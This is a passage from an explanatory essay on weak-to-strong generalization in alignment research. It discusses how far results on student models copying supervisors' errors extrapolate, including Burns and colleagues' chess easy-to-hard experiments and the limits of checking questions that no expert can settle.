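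### How far the results would carry

Some extrapolations are fairly safe. If a student copies few of its raters' mistakes on a random sample of questions that experts have settled, it will probably behave similarly on new questions of the same kind with similar raters. Having experts answer a few of the new questions would reveal a large change. If copying changes smoothly with expertise across several groups of raters, the results could also support extrapolating to raters slightly more expert than the best group.

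The alignment plan of Burns and colleagues assumes that the first models able to automate alignment research will be only moderately superhuman. Their example is a gap of four orders of magnitude in effective compute between supervisor and student, and their experiments with small supervisors covered larger gaps. If the assumption holds, developers would not have to extrapolate to gaps of an untested size, but they would still have to extrapolate from model supervisors to human ones and to knowledge that people don't have.

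Moving from easy questions to hard ones is riskier, even with perfect labels. Burns and colleagues trained models on true solutions to easy chess puzzles and tested them on harder ones. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. Preliminary results on language tasks were more encouraging. A developer with reliable labels only for easy cases would not know in advance which of these results to expect.

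For questions that no expert, checker or later event will settle, developers have to assume that people's mistakes are no more predictable, and the student model's own answers no harder to elicit, than on the questions they could test. Putting more effort into labelling can make the first assumption more plausible, and probing the model's internals could do the same for the second. But if people share a misconception and the model has learned it, neither check would reveal the error.
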